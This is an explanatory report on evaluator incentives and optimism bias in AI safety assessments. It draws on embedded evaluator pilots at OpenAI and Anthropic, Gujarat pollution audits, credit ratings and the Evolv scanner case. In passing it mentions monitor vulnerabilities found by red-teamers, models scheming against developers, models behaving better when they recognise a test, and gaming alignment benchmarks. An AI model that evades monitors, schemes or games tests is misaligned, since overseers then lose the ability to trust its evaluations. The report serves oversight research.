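# Paying AI evaluators to find failures as a correction for optimism bias

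## Who tests AI systems, who pays them, and what optimism bias means

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations resemble exams, in which the evaluator gives a model several hundred problems in coding or biology and counts the right answers. In others, called red teaming, a tester spends days or weeks trying to get the model to give forbidden help, or to get a dangerous action past the software that monitors the model. Evaluators have recently also begun to spend considerable time reading training records, logs and the developer's written case that a system is safe. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, and customers, investors, insurers and governments use them to decide how far to trust it.

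The company that built an AI system usually either runs the assessment or chooses who can examine the system closely, so published results may make the system look better than it is. One proposed remedy is to give evaluators a financial stake in finding failures. Software companies already pay hackers for each bug they find, and investors who bet against a firm profit when its stock falls. Whether such incentives would make AI assessments better or only more negative depends on what is wrong with the assessments now.

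### Who does the testing

Developers' own staff are the first to test AI systems. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests as a supplement to those the company runs under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged external tests in areas including offensive hacking, deception and planning biology lab work.

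Few outsiders get to test AI models before launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five outside assessors: the British government's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI had given assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved partway through development) as well as the versions it was about to launch. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which models covertly work against the people who built them. Taxpayers pay the staff of the two government institutes.

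Other testers, such as academics, hobbyists and journalists, use the same product as any customer. Most are unpaid, though some companies offer bounties for particular kinds of flaw. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They argue that outsiders with only this access can seldom tell under what conditions a developer ran a test, whether its conclusion applies to other situations, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. When a developer does grant more access, it does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

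Brundage and colleagues sort possible audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice on the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that stand to grow if companies accept more auditing. That is a reason to read their recommendations with some care, but less of a reason to doubt their description of the contracts, since these organisations sign them.

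### The terms of access in late 2026

The early contracts were even stricter. METR examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and it says in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It asked people not to call that work an audit.

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies called for slowing frontier development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their firms. Apollo Research welcomed the promise in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that without enough access, resources and influence on real decisions, such arrangements "may not amount to much".

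According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gave a METR team employee-like access on 15 October, and the team will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require narrow redactions because, it says, some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors. It shows that evidence to a few experts and lets them publish their conclusions. The METR team has six members, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work, but evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

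Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a redaction right can remove. The report examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its top-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings relied on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions and where evidence is missing, but they have no way to check those conclusions.

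Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced four embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, had already reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before the findings were published.

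The four assignments differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
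- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which are meant to catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the most important clauses in Apollo's case. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

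Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each participating staff member beforehand. It also decides whether to grant further access, and Transluce will report what access it requested and received. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

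That last point is the main complaint against the programme. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen and the work is valuable, but considers the promise unmet. By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), which may leave the group unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

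### Who pays

Evaluators receive less money from AI developers than a newcomer might expect. METR relies mainly on donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it does use large amounts of free model access from the companies. METR reported in *Updates*, a running list of its publications, that it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and desks. By contrast, Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

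Anthropic's test of independence is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial requirement. The operational requirement is harder for any evaluator to meet, because studying unreleased models requires continued access from the developer. Even a nonprofit with no fee at stake can lose access it depends on. This report therefore uses "developer-paid evaluator" for any assessor whom the assessed company chooses, pays or gives access to its models.

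### Optimism bias as an error with a sign

Take the safety that an assessment reports and subtract the safety that the system really has. If the difference is positive, the report was too rosy. One rosy report may be bad luck. Optimism bias is the part that persists on average:

bias = E[R − S]

where R is reported safety, S is true safety and E means the average over many assessments. Nobody has to intend it.

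When a test measures capability, optimism bias favors the result the developer would like, which may be a high or a low score. A developer wants a high score on a coding exam, so optimism there means overstating what the model can do. It means understating the model's ability on a test of whether it can help build a weapon, because there the developer wants a low score.

Counting flaws makes the definition concrete. A missed flaw is a real flaw that the assessment does not report, and a false alarm is a reported flaw that is not real or does not matter. Suppose every flaw weighs the same and lowers safety by one point. A system with N real flaws then has S = −N. An assessment with M missed flaws and F false alarms lists N − M + F flaws, so R = −(N − M + F), and

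R − S = M − F

Optimism bias is missed flaws minus false alarms. An evaluator can reduce it by missing fewer flaws or by raising more false alarms, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

### Where the optimism comes from

The simplest source of optimism bias is too little searching. In 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several novel vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic that spring, with a similar result. It took a few weeks of deliberate attacks to find these flaws. Looking in the wrong place also produces optimism bias. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model shortly before release miss dangers that arise earlier, while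 the company is already using the model internally. These tests also miss weaknesses in the company's own procedures, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Lenient judgement is a separate problem, because two people can grade the same evidence differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to game it. When evidence is this open to interpretation, a judge's inclinations can easily affect the grade.

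Withheld findings also create optimism bias, because the public does not hear about them even when the evaluator searched hard and judged fairly. Examples are Transluce's silence on internal-only models and the handling of an employee's remark that OpenAI will not attest to and Apollo cannot confirm. This bias does not affect every reader, since a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

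Finally, the developer may choose the evaluator or the test. This produces optimism even when every evaluator is honest. For example, a company might get opinions from five assessors who are right on average, and whose errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. If it publishes only the most flattering opinion, it will overstate its safety by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

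### Four ways to pay an evaluator

Either the developer or the people who rely on the report can pay the evaluator, and the pay can depend on finding flaws or on being accurate. Which mistakes cost the evaluator money depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | What earns the money | Does a missed flaw cost the evaluator? | Does a false alarm cost the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-paid | An assessment that the company commissions or admits | Rarely, unless it becomes a scandal | Yes: the company disputes it and may go elsewhere |
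| User-paid | A report that customers or investors find reliable | Yes, if the flaw later hurts them | Yes, if it scares them away from a sound system |
| Flaw-paid | A flaw found, or a failure that occurs | Yes: the evaluator forgoes the reward | Only if somebody checks claims and rejects bad ones |
| Accuracy-paid | A report that matches a later independent check | Yes | Yes |

These incentives are theoretical. In the developer-paid row, a true and embarrassing finding can harm the evaluator as much as a false one, and studies in other industries have measured how this affects reports. A donor-funded group such as METR takes no fee from the developer but stays in this row for as long as it needs the company's permission to test its systems.

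Paying for flaws most directly affects how hard evaluators search, because it gives them a reason to spend the extra three weeks looking. It does much less to stop findings from being withheld if the sponsor can pay for a report and keep it secret. A developer that writes the rules of its own bounty can also still exclude the systems it would rather not have tested.

### Why less optimistic is not the same as more accurate

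Suppose a system has ten real flaws. Evaluator A reports four of them and nothing else, so A's optimism (missed flaws minus false alarms) is +6. Evaluator B reports the same four plus six spurious flaws, so B's optimism is zero. But B has made twelve mistakes to A's six, and an engineer who works through B's list wastes more than half of the effort. Rewarding evaluators for each reported flaw without checking whether it is real would lead A to report spurious flaws as B does.

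Evaluator C reports nine of the real flaws and twenty spurious ones. C is far too pessimistic, at −19, and makes twenty-one mistakes in all, but may still be the one to hire. If a missed flaw does w times the harm of a false alarm, A's mistakes do 6w units of harm and C's do w + 20, so C's do less harm when w exceeds four. For a flaw that lets a stranger take over a hospital's computers, w is easily above four, but for a chatbot's occasional rudeness it may not be.

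The same thing happens when an assessment produces a single score. The average squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance, which is how much the estimate scatters from one assessment to the next. An evaluator with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an average squared error of 5. A scheme that removes the bias but raises the variance to 9 makes the scores worse, because the average squared error rises to 9.

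Paying evaluators for accuracy would address these problems directly, if someone could later establish the truth. That is often easy for a software vulnerability, because a checker can test whether the exploit works. It is harder for the risk that a model will one day act against its developers, because Cotra's complaint about missing methods applies to the checker as much as to the first evaluator.

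## What happens when the assessed company pays the assessor

Measuring how much a company's payment biases an assessment requires a second assessment of the same thing by someone with nothing to gain, and such pairs are rare. The best set comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who hired the pollution auditors and had the pollution measured again. Corporate bonds are another source, because agencies paid by different parties often rate the same bond. The direct evidence on AI is much thinner and comes mainly from a small simulation and a scandal over a weapons scanner.

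### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit in three different seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm may not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for a false report. Despite these rules, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the system unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements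 they had not taken.

The economists worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The 240 control plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. The other 233 came under new rules:

- The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit.
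- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, at the same outlets and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but not when or where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

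Auditors did not earn more for finding violations. An auditor who invented or hid pollution would lose money because their readings would differ from the back-checks. However, the scoring penalised consistent bias more than carelessness. It averaged the signed differences between the auditor's readings and the back-checks, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still look accurate.

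### How much the auditors had left out

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of control plants. The auditors there had no warning that anyone might check their work, and the results had no effect on their pay.

| Who hires and pays the auditor | Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | Within the limit, according to the back-check | Gap |
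|---|---|---|---|
| The plant (control group) | 84.5% of readings | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| The central pool, with the other reforms | about 67% | about 61.5% | about 5 points |

The figures in the second row are approximate because they are derived from Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates. The new system cut the 29-point gap in the first row, their main measure of false compliance, by about 80%.

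The chimney dust readings show most clearly how the false reports came about. Auditors in the control group put only 7% of readings above the limit, against 59% in the back-checks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checkers did. Apparently it was cheaper to write down a number slightly under the limit than to take a sample, even at a plant that would have passed easily, so the false reports came from skipped tests as well as favouritism.

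The 29 points are the violations that auditors missed minus any they wrongly reported, as a share of all readings. The back-checkers found about 44% of control readings over the limit, so auditors hired by the plants left out, on balance, roughly two thirds of the violations. Under the new system the share was about one seventh. Invented violations could in principle also have narrowed the gap, but the new pay did not reward them and the accuracy bonus discouraged them.

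Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported fewer compliant readings at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The firms used the same staff and equipment at both, which suggests that the difference came from their incentives and not from the new system attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, however. At plants under the new system, 39% of the auditors' dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

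Some factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty control plants also influence the result. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

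The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### Which reform did the work

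Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks and the accuracy pay. The 80% figure comes from the last season of the second year, when all four were in force, so it cannot be used to estimate the effect of changing only who pays the assessor.

Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group when accuracy pay began. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but it is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. There is more tentative evidence that control-group auditors became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants, presumably because they had learned that their work might be checked.

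Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep guessing. And if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some checking.

The Gujarat result suggests that changing evaluators' incentives can help, but it gives less support to paying them to find flaws, because most of the optimism bias disappeared without a reward for bad news. The cost was modest, at about $1,300 per plant against benefits that Duflo and colleagues tentatively put at $7,300. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the evaluation, the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015.

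### Credit ratings before and after 1974

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay the American agencies that produce these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In the four years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but the issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

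*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because the rise was measured against Moody's ratings, it can't be explained by bonds in general becoming safer. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. It appeared only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, so it is hard to attribute to a general change in S&P's methods.

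This is good evidence that the payment model moved the ratings, but it doesn't show which ratings were right. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) uses the same switch to argue that the higher ratings were better informed. Companies should be more willing to share private information with an agency they have a contract with. Consistent with this, the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, and these agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after the change. S&P may have rated some companies too low before the switch, when it had to rely on outside information.

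The two findings are compatible because an agency can give in to its clients a little and still make fewer mistakes overall, if it learns enough from working closely with them. METR and Apollo Research face much the same tradeoff when they accept a developer's conditions in exchange for access to unreleased models.

By the 2000s the balance looked worse. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that S&P and Moody's have both settled with the US government for contributing to the financial crisis by inflating ratings of mortgage-backed securities. Settlements do not measure bias, but a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, comes closer. It compared two teams inside a single agency, one more concerned with business and another that monitored ratings after they were issued. The monitoring team judged packages of debt more accurately, and where the two teams differed,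 the difference predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better information than the more commercial team's ratings reflected.

Ratings inflation can also build up slowly. *Blessing or Curse?* (2026) reports that Chinese issuer-paid agencies raised their average ratings by 1.73 notches between 2006 and 2020, after allowing for changes in the companies' finances. Firms that benefited went on to have lower profits and a higher risk of default, so the higher ratings do not appear to reflect superior knowledge. But every agency in that comparison charged issuers, so the increase alone cannot show how much the payment model contributed.

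### When investors pay instead

Egan-Jones, a smaller American agency, charges investors. The CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality...* (2014) summarises a study of 588 companies that S&P already rated when Egan-Jones began covering them between 1999 and 2011. After Egan-Jones began its coverage, S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to default risk, as estimated by a standard financial model. The market also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades, which suggests that traders were learning more from them.

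S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones gave the lower rating, which looks more like fear of embarrassment than copying. But earlier research found that when Fitch, a third issuer-paid agency, entered the market, ratings from S&P and Moody's became less informative and friendlier to issuers. A new competitor therefore improved ratings only when it had different customers from the existing agencies.

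Managers may also behave differently. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that companies stopped making their earnings look better than they were after Egan-Jones began rating them. The effect of Egan-Jones's coverage on disclosure was stronger where managers had more reason to hide bad news. Coverage by S&P was not associated with any change in what managers disclosed.

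Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that its ratings were not consistently better. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was more lenient, and its accuracy was similar or worse. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden large downgrades, but it also reversed its rating changes more often.

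The findings conflict less than they seem to. If pressure from Egan-Jones made S&P stricter, a later comparison could find S&P the stricter of the two even though the payment model matters a great deal. Researchers who compare the agencies side by side miss any effect each has had on the other. They also have only one investor-paid agency to study, so it is difficult to separate the effect of its customers from the effect of its size or methods. S&P and Fitch have the same payment model, but one is stricter than Egan-Jones and the other is more lenient, so other differences between agencies clearly matter a lot.

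A deeper problem is that investors do not always want accurate ratings. American insurers must hold capital against the bonds they own, and lower-rated bonds require more. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) lists the capital charge for every $100 of corporate bonds as $0.40 in the safest band, $1.30 in the next and $4.60 in the one below, where "junk" begins. An insurer that wants the higher interest on a risky bond without the higher capital charge has reason to welcome a generous rating.

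Fazeli looked for this in ratings from 2013 to 2015. Among otherwise similar bonds, those with the highest yields were the most likely to get a better rating from Egan-Jones, especially near the border with junk. Moody's ratings did not show this pattern. The result comes from an early draft, and Egan-Jones may have sincerely disagreed with the market, which considers a bond risky when its yield is high. Still, the incentive exists, and it pushes a user-paid evaluator towards the same optimism as a developer-paid one.

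Some investors profit from bad news about a company, so ratings paid for by investors can also be biased. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, Tang, Peytcheva and Li (2018) asked graduate business students to play rating analysts. Each student saw a rating model's output for two companies and learned whether an important client of the agency would gain if their value rose (a "long" position) or fell (a "short" one). Students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ones when it was short. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated, and so more likely to notice an inaccurate rating.

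The students were not professional analysts, but their situation was plausible. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Egan-Jones had falsely denied knowing whether clients were long or short. Its founder and main analyst had received that information in at least three cases. The students with a short client are especially relevant here because their client would profit from flaws. Given the same facts as the other students, they gave harsher grades. Psychologists have measured a similar allegiance effect among experts hired by lawyers.

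Investor-paid rating agencies have remained small, and free-riding may be part of the reason. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models a market in which investors benefit from ratings they did not pay for, which helps to stop investor-paid agencies from taking over. AI customers would have the same problem. Once one hospital has paid for an honest test of a diagnostic system, the other hospitals would rather read the result than pay for their own.

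### Evolv's weapons scanner

The clearest AI case is that of Evolv Technologies, which sells Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner it promoted as using AI to detect weapons without making people empty their pockets. More than 800 American schools had the scanner, according to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency. In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, field-tested it at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. NCS4's public report in March 2022 gave it 2.84 points out of 3. Evolv advertised the result as coming from a "fully independent third party".

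*NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, an investigation by the security technology publication IPVM, gives a different account based on more than a thousand pages of documents. Evolv had paid for the test. Two people familiar with such deals put the price at around $20,000, and Evolv also sponsored NCS4 conference lunches at $10,000 each. The company drafted the scoring criteria, which gave more weight to features such as working indicator lights than to finding weapons. An Evolv executive complained that the results in the first draft of the report seemed "lower than expected", and at least fourteen drafts followed.

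This process produced a 52-page private version and a 25-page public one, NBC Chicago reported. IPVM obtained the private version when the university mistakenly released it in response to a records request. It showed that the scanner had detected 53% of knives and none of certain types. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* gives 58% for knives and adds that the machine missed two small handguns. The public version contained only an average score for weapons detection and left out comments from the evaluators, who had recommended telling customers about the weak results.

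Evolv and NCS4 dispute much of this. NCS4 told IPVM that Evolv had only given feedback through tracked changes, that nobody at NCS4 had altered the individual ratings, and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It also said that such reports were not meant to validate a product. Evolv defended having two versions by saying that a detailed public report would help people smuggle weapons past its machines. It offered the private version to customers who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

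Even on Evolv's account, the public got a shorter report without the detailed weapons results. The case is unusually informative about one source of optimism bias because the evaluators had found and recorded the flaw, yet schools could learn nothing about the knives from the public score. Paying those evaluators a bonus for each failure would have changed little as long as Evolv could decide which version to publish. Evolv's security argument resembles Anthropic's reason for redacting some of METR's evidence. Such arguments can be sound, but a head teacher choosing a scanner needs to know that it may miss nearly half of the knives, and Evolv could disclose that without explaining how to get a knife through.

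The Federal Trade Commission sued Evolv in November 2024. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the count about the test, which alleged that Evolv had called the report independent without disclosing that it had helped to design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored the lunches. The main count concerned exaggerated claims about the scanner.

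Evolv agreed to settle, so no court weighed the evidence. According to the FTC, the settlement bans misleading claims about tests and their results and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. There was no fine. Gizmodo quoted Evolv's interim chief executive as saying that the case was about "past marketing language" and that the agency had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness.

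The scanner case also shows why a tougher evaluator would need to report false alarms as well as missed weapons. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a school's scanner had reportedly missed. The school then raised the sensitivity, and according to the complaint the false alarm rate reached 50%. An assessment that counted only missed knives would have rated the new setting an improvement, even though staff were searching bags because laptops and water bottles had set off the scanner.

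### Evidence on AI models

Evolv is one company, and it became famous because something had gone wrong, so its case can't be used to estimate how often paid assessments of AI are misleading. The case also involves a physical scanner, so it provides little evidence about how a paid evaluator judges a chatbot or a coding agent.

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) are concerned about companies such as Scale AI that sell training data to language model developers and also publish rankings of those developers' models. They argue that a ranking could favour paying customers even if everyone involved is honest, because the people who write the training data may also grade the results, and they will tend to prefer models that have learned their style.

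Researchers simulated this arrangement with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing data companies that also grade their customers' models. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. Both copies then responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which response was better. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 50.7% of comparisons, while Claude preferred that copy in 39.1%. A developer could therefore raise its model's win rate by more than eleven percentage points by having its data supplier do the grading.

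The simulation involved no payments, so it measures shared taste rather than the effect of pay. It was also small, and it used AI models from 2024 as judges in place of human experts. But it points to a source of bias that financial independence would not necessarily remove. An evaluator who takes no fee could still favour a model because both learned from the same people.

Neither Evolv nor this simulation gives a figure for AI comparable to Gujarat's 29 points. To get one, an independent team would have to take a set of results that developers had published and repeat the same tests on the same versions of the models. A single discrepancy would be weak evidence of bias, because scores vary from run to run and depend on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and whether its safeguards are on. If the published results were biased, they would differ from the repeated ones consistently,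 across many systems, in the direction the developer wants.

Comparing favourable results by source of funding would be easier, but developers may admit evaluators who already think well of them. Gujarat avoided this problem by assigning auditors at random. Its back-checkers could also go to the same drain ten days later and take another sample. The outside assessors now at OpenAI and Anthropic have no such arrangement, though Transluce's pilot will at least let one outside team examine OpenAI's own measurements.

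## How a reward for flaws changes effort and reporting

Gujarat's auditors became more truthful although nobody paid them extra for bad news. Under a reward for flaws, by contrast, an evaluator who searches hard and finds nothing earns nothing. Economists have modelled how such a reward affects how much evaluators search and how truthfully they report, and a small example shows most of what they found.

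### The price of a thorough search

Suppose an AI system has a serious flaw with probability 0.5. An evaluator can look for it with low effort, which costs 10 (thousand dollars, say, in time and computing) and finds an existing flaw with probability 0.3. High effort costs 40 and finds it with probability 0.8. The sponsor cannot see how hard the evaluator works, but pays a reward R for a flaw that it can confirm. On average the evaluator then earns:

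- with low effort, 0.5 × 0.3 × R − 10 = 0.15R − 10
- with high effort, 0.5 × 0.8 × R − 40 = 0.4R − 40

High effort is the better choice only if 0.25R exceeds 30, so the reward must be above 120. Between about 67 and 120, the evaluator makes a low-effort search, and below 67 searching loses money. A reward of 100 may look fair because it covers the cost of a high-effort search, but it is too low because a low-effort search makes a profit of 5.

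A flat fee doesn't reward effort. An evaluator who receives 60 whatever the result saves 30 by searching less, so only conscience, reputation or the threat of a back-check gives them a reason to be thorough.

Competition between evaluators raises the reward needed for high effort. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) model a software company that posts a bounty and hackers who then decide how hard to search. Each hacker searches less hard when more hackers are searching, because another may find the flaw first. Suppose two evaluators search the example system independently, and a coin toss decides who gets the reward if both find the flaw. The reward must now exceed 200 for both to choose high effort, but together they would then find an existing flaw 96% of the time.

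Real bug hunters respond to money. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) reports that Google received more high-value bugs after it raised its bounties by up to 200% in July 2024.

### What a clean report tells the reader

Most readers of an assessment want to know how worried to be when it lists no serious flaw. Let d be the chance that the evaluator both finds and reports a flaw that exists. Bayes' rule then gives

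P(flaw | clean report) = 0.5(1 − d) / [0.5(1 − d) + 0.5] = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

| Evaluator | d | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, reports everything | 0.3 | 41% |
| High effort, reports everything | 0.8 | 17% |
| High effort, suppresses half of its findings | 0.4 | 38% |
| Developer-paid, suppresses every finding | 0 | 50% |

A reward above 120 therefore lowers the chance of a flaw after a clean report from 41% to 17%. If a developer-paid evaluator suppresses every finding, the chance stays at 50% however hard the evaluator worked, because the report is clean whether or not there is a flaw. A diligent evaluator who hides half of the flaws tells the reader little more than a lazy one who hides none.

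To use these figures, readers need to know which row applies, and they can't tell when an evaluator paid for finding flaws reports none. Suppose the sponsor offers 150 because it believes high effort costs the evaluator 40, when it actually costs 70. The evaluator then chooses low effort, so the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 41%, but a reader who assumes high effort will put it at 17%. A public bounty is even harder to interpret, because a lack of submissions may mean that nobody looked, in which case the chance is still 50%. The reward also gives evaluators no reason to document a search that found nothing, although readers need that record.

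Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, suggest planting bugs on purpose. The sponsor knows where they are, so it can see how many people are searching and how far they have got. In the example, a reader who thinks high and low effort are equally likely should put the chance of a real flaw at 31% after a clean report. If the sponsor has hidden five extra flaws, each as hard to find as a real one, that chance falls to 19% when the evaluator reports four of them and nothing else, and rises to 41% when it reports only one.

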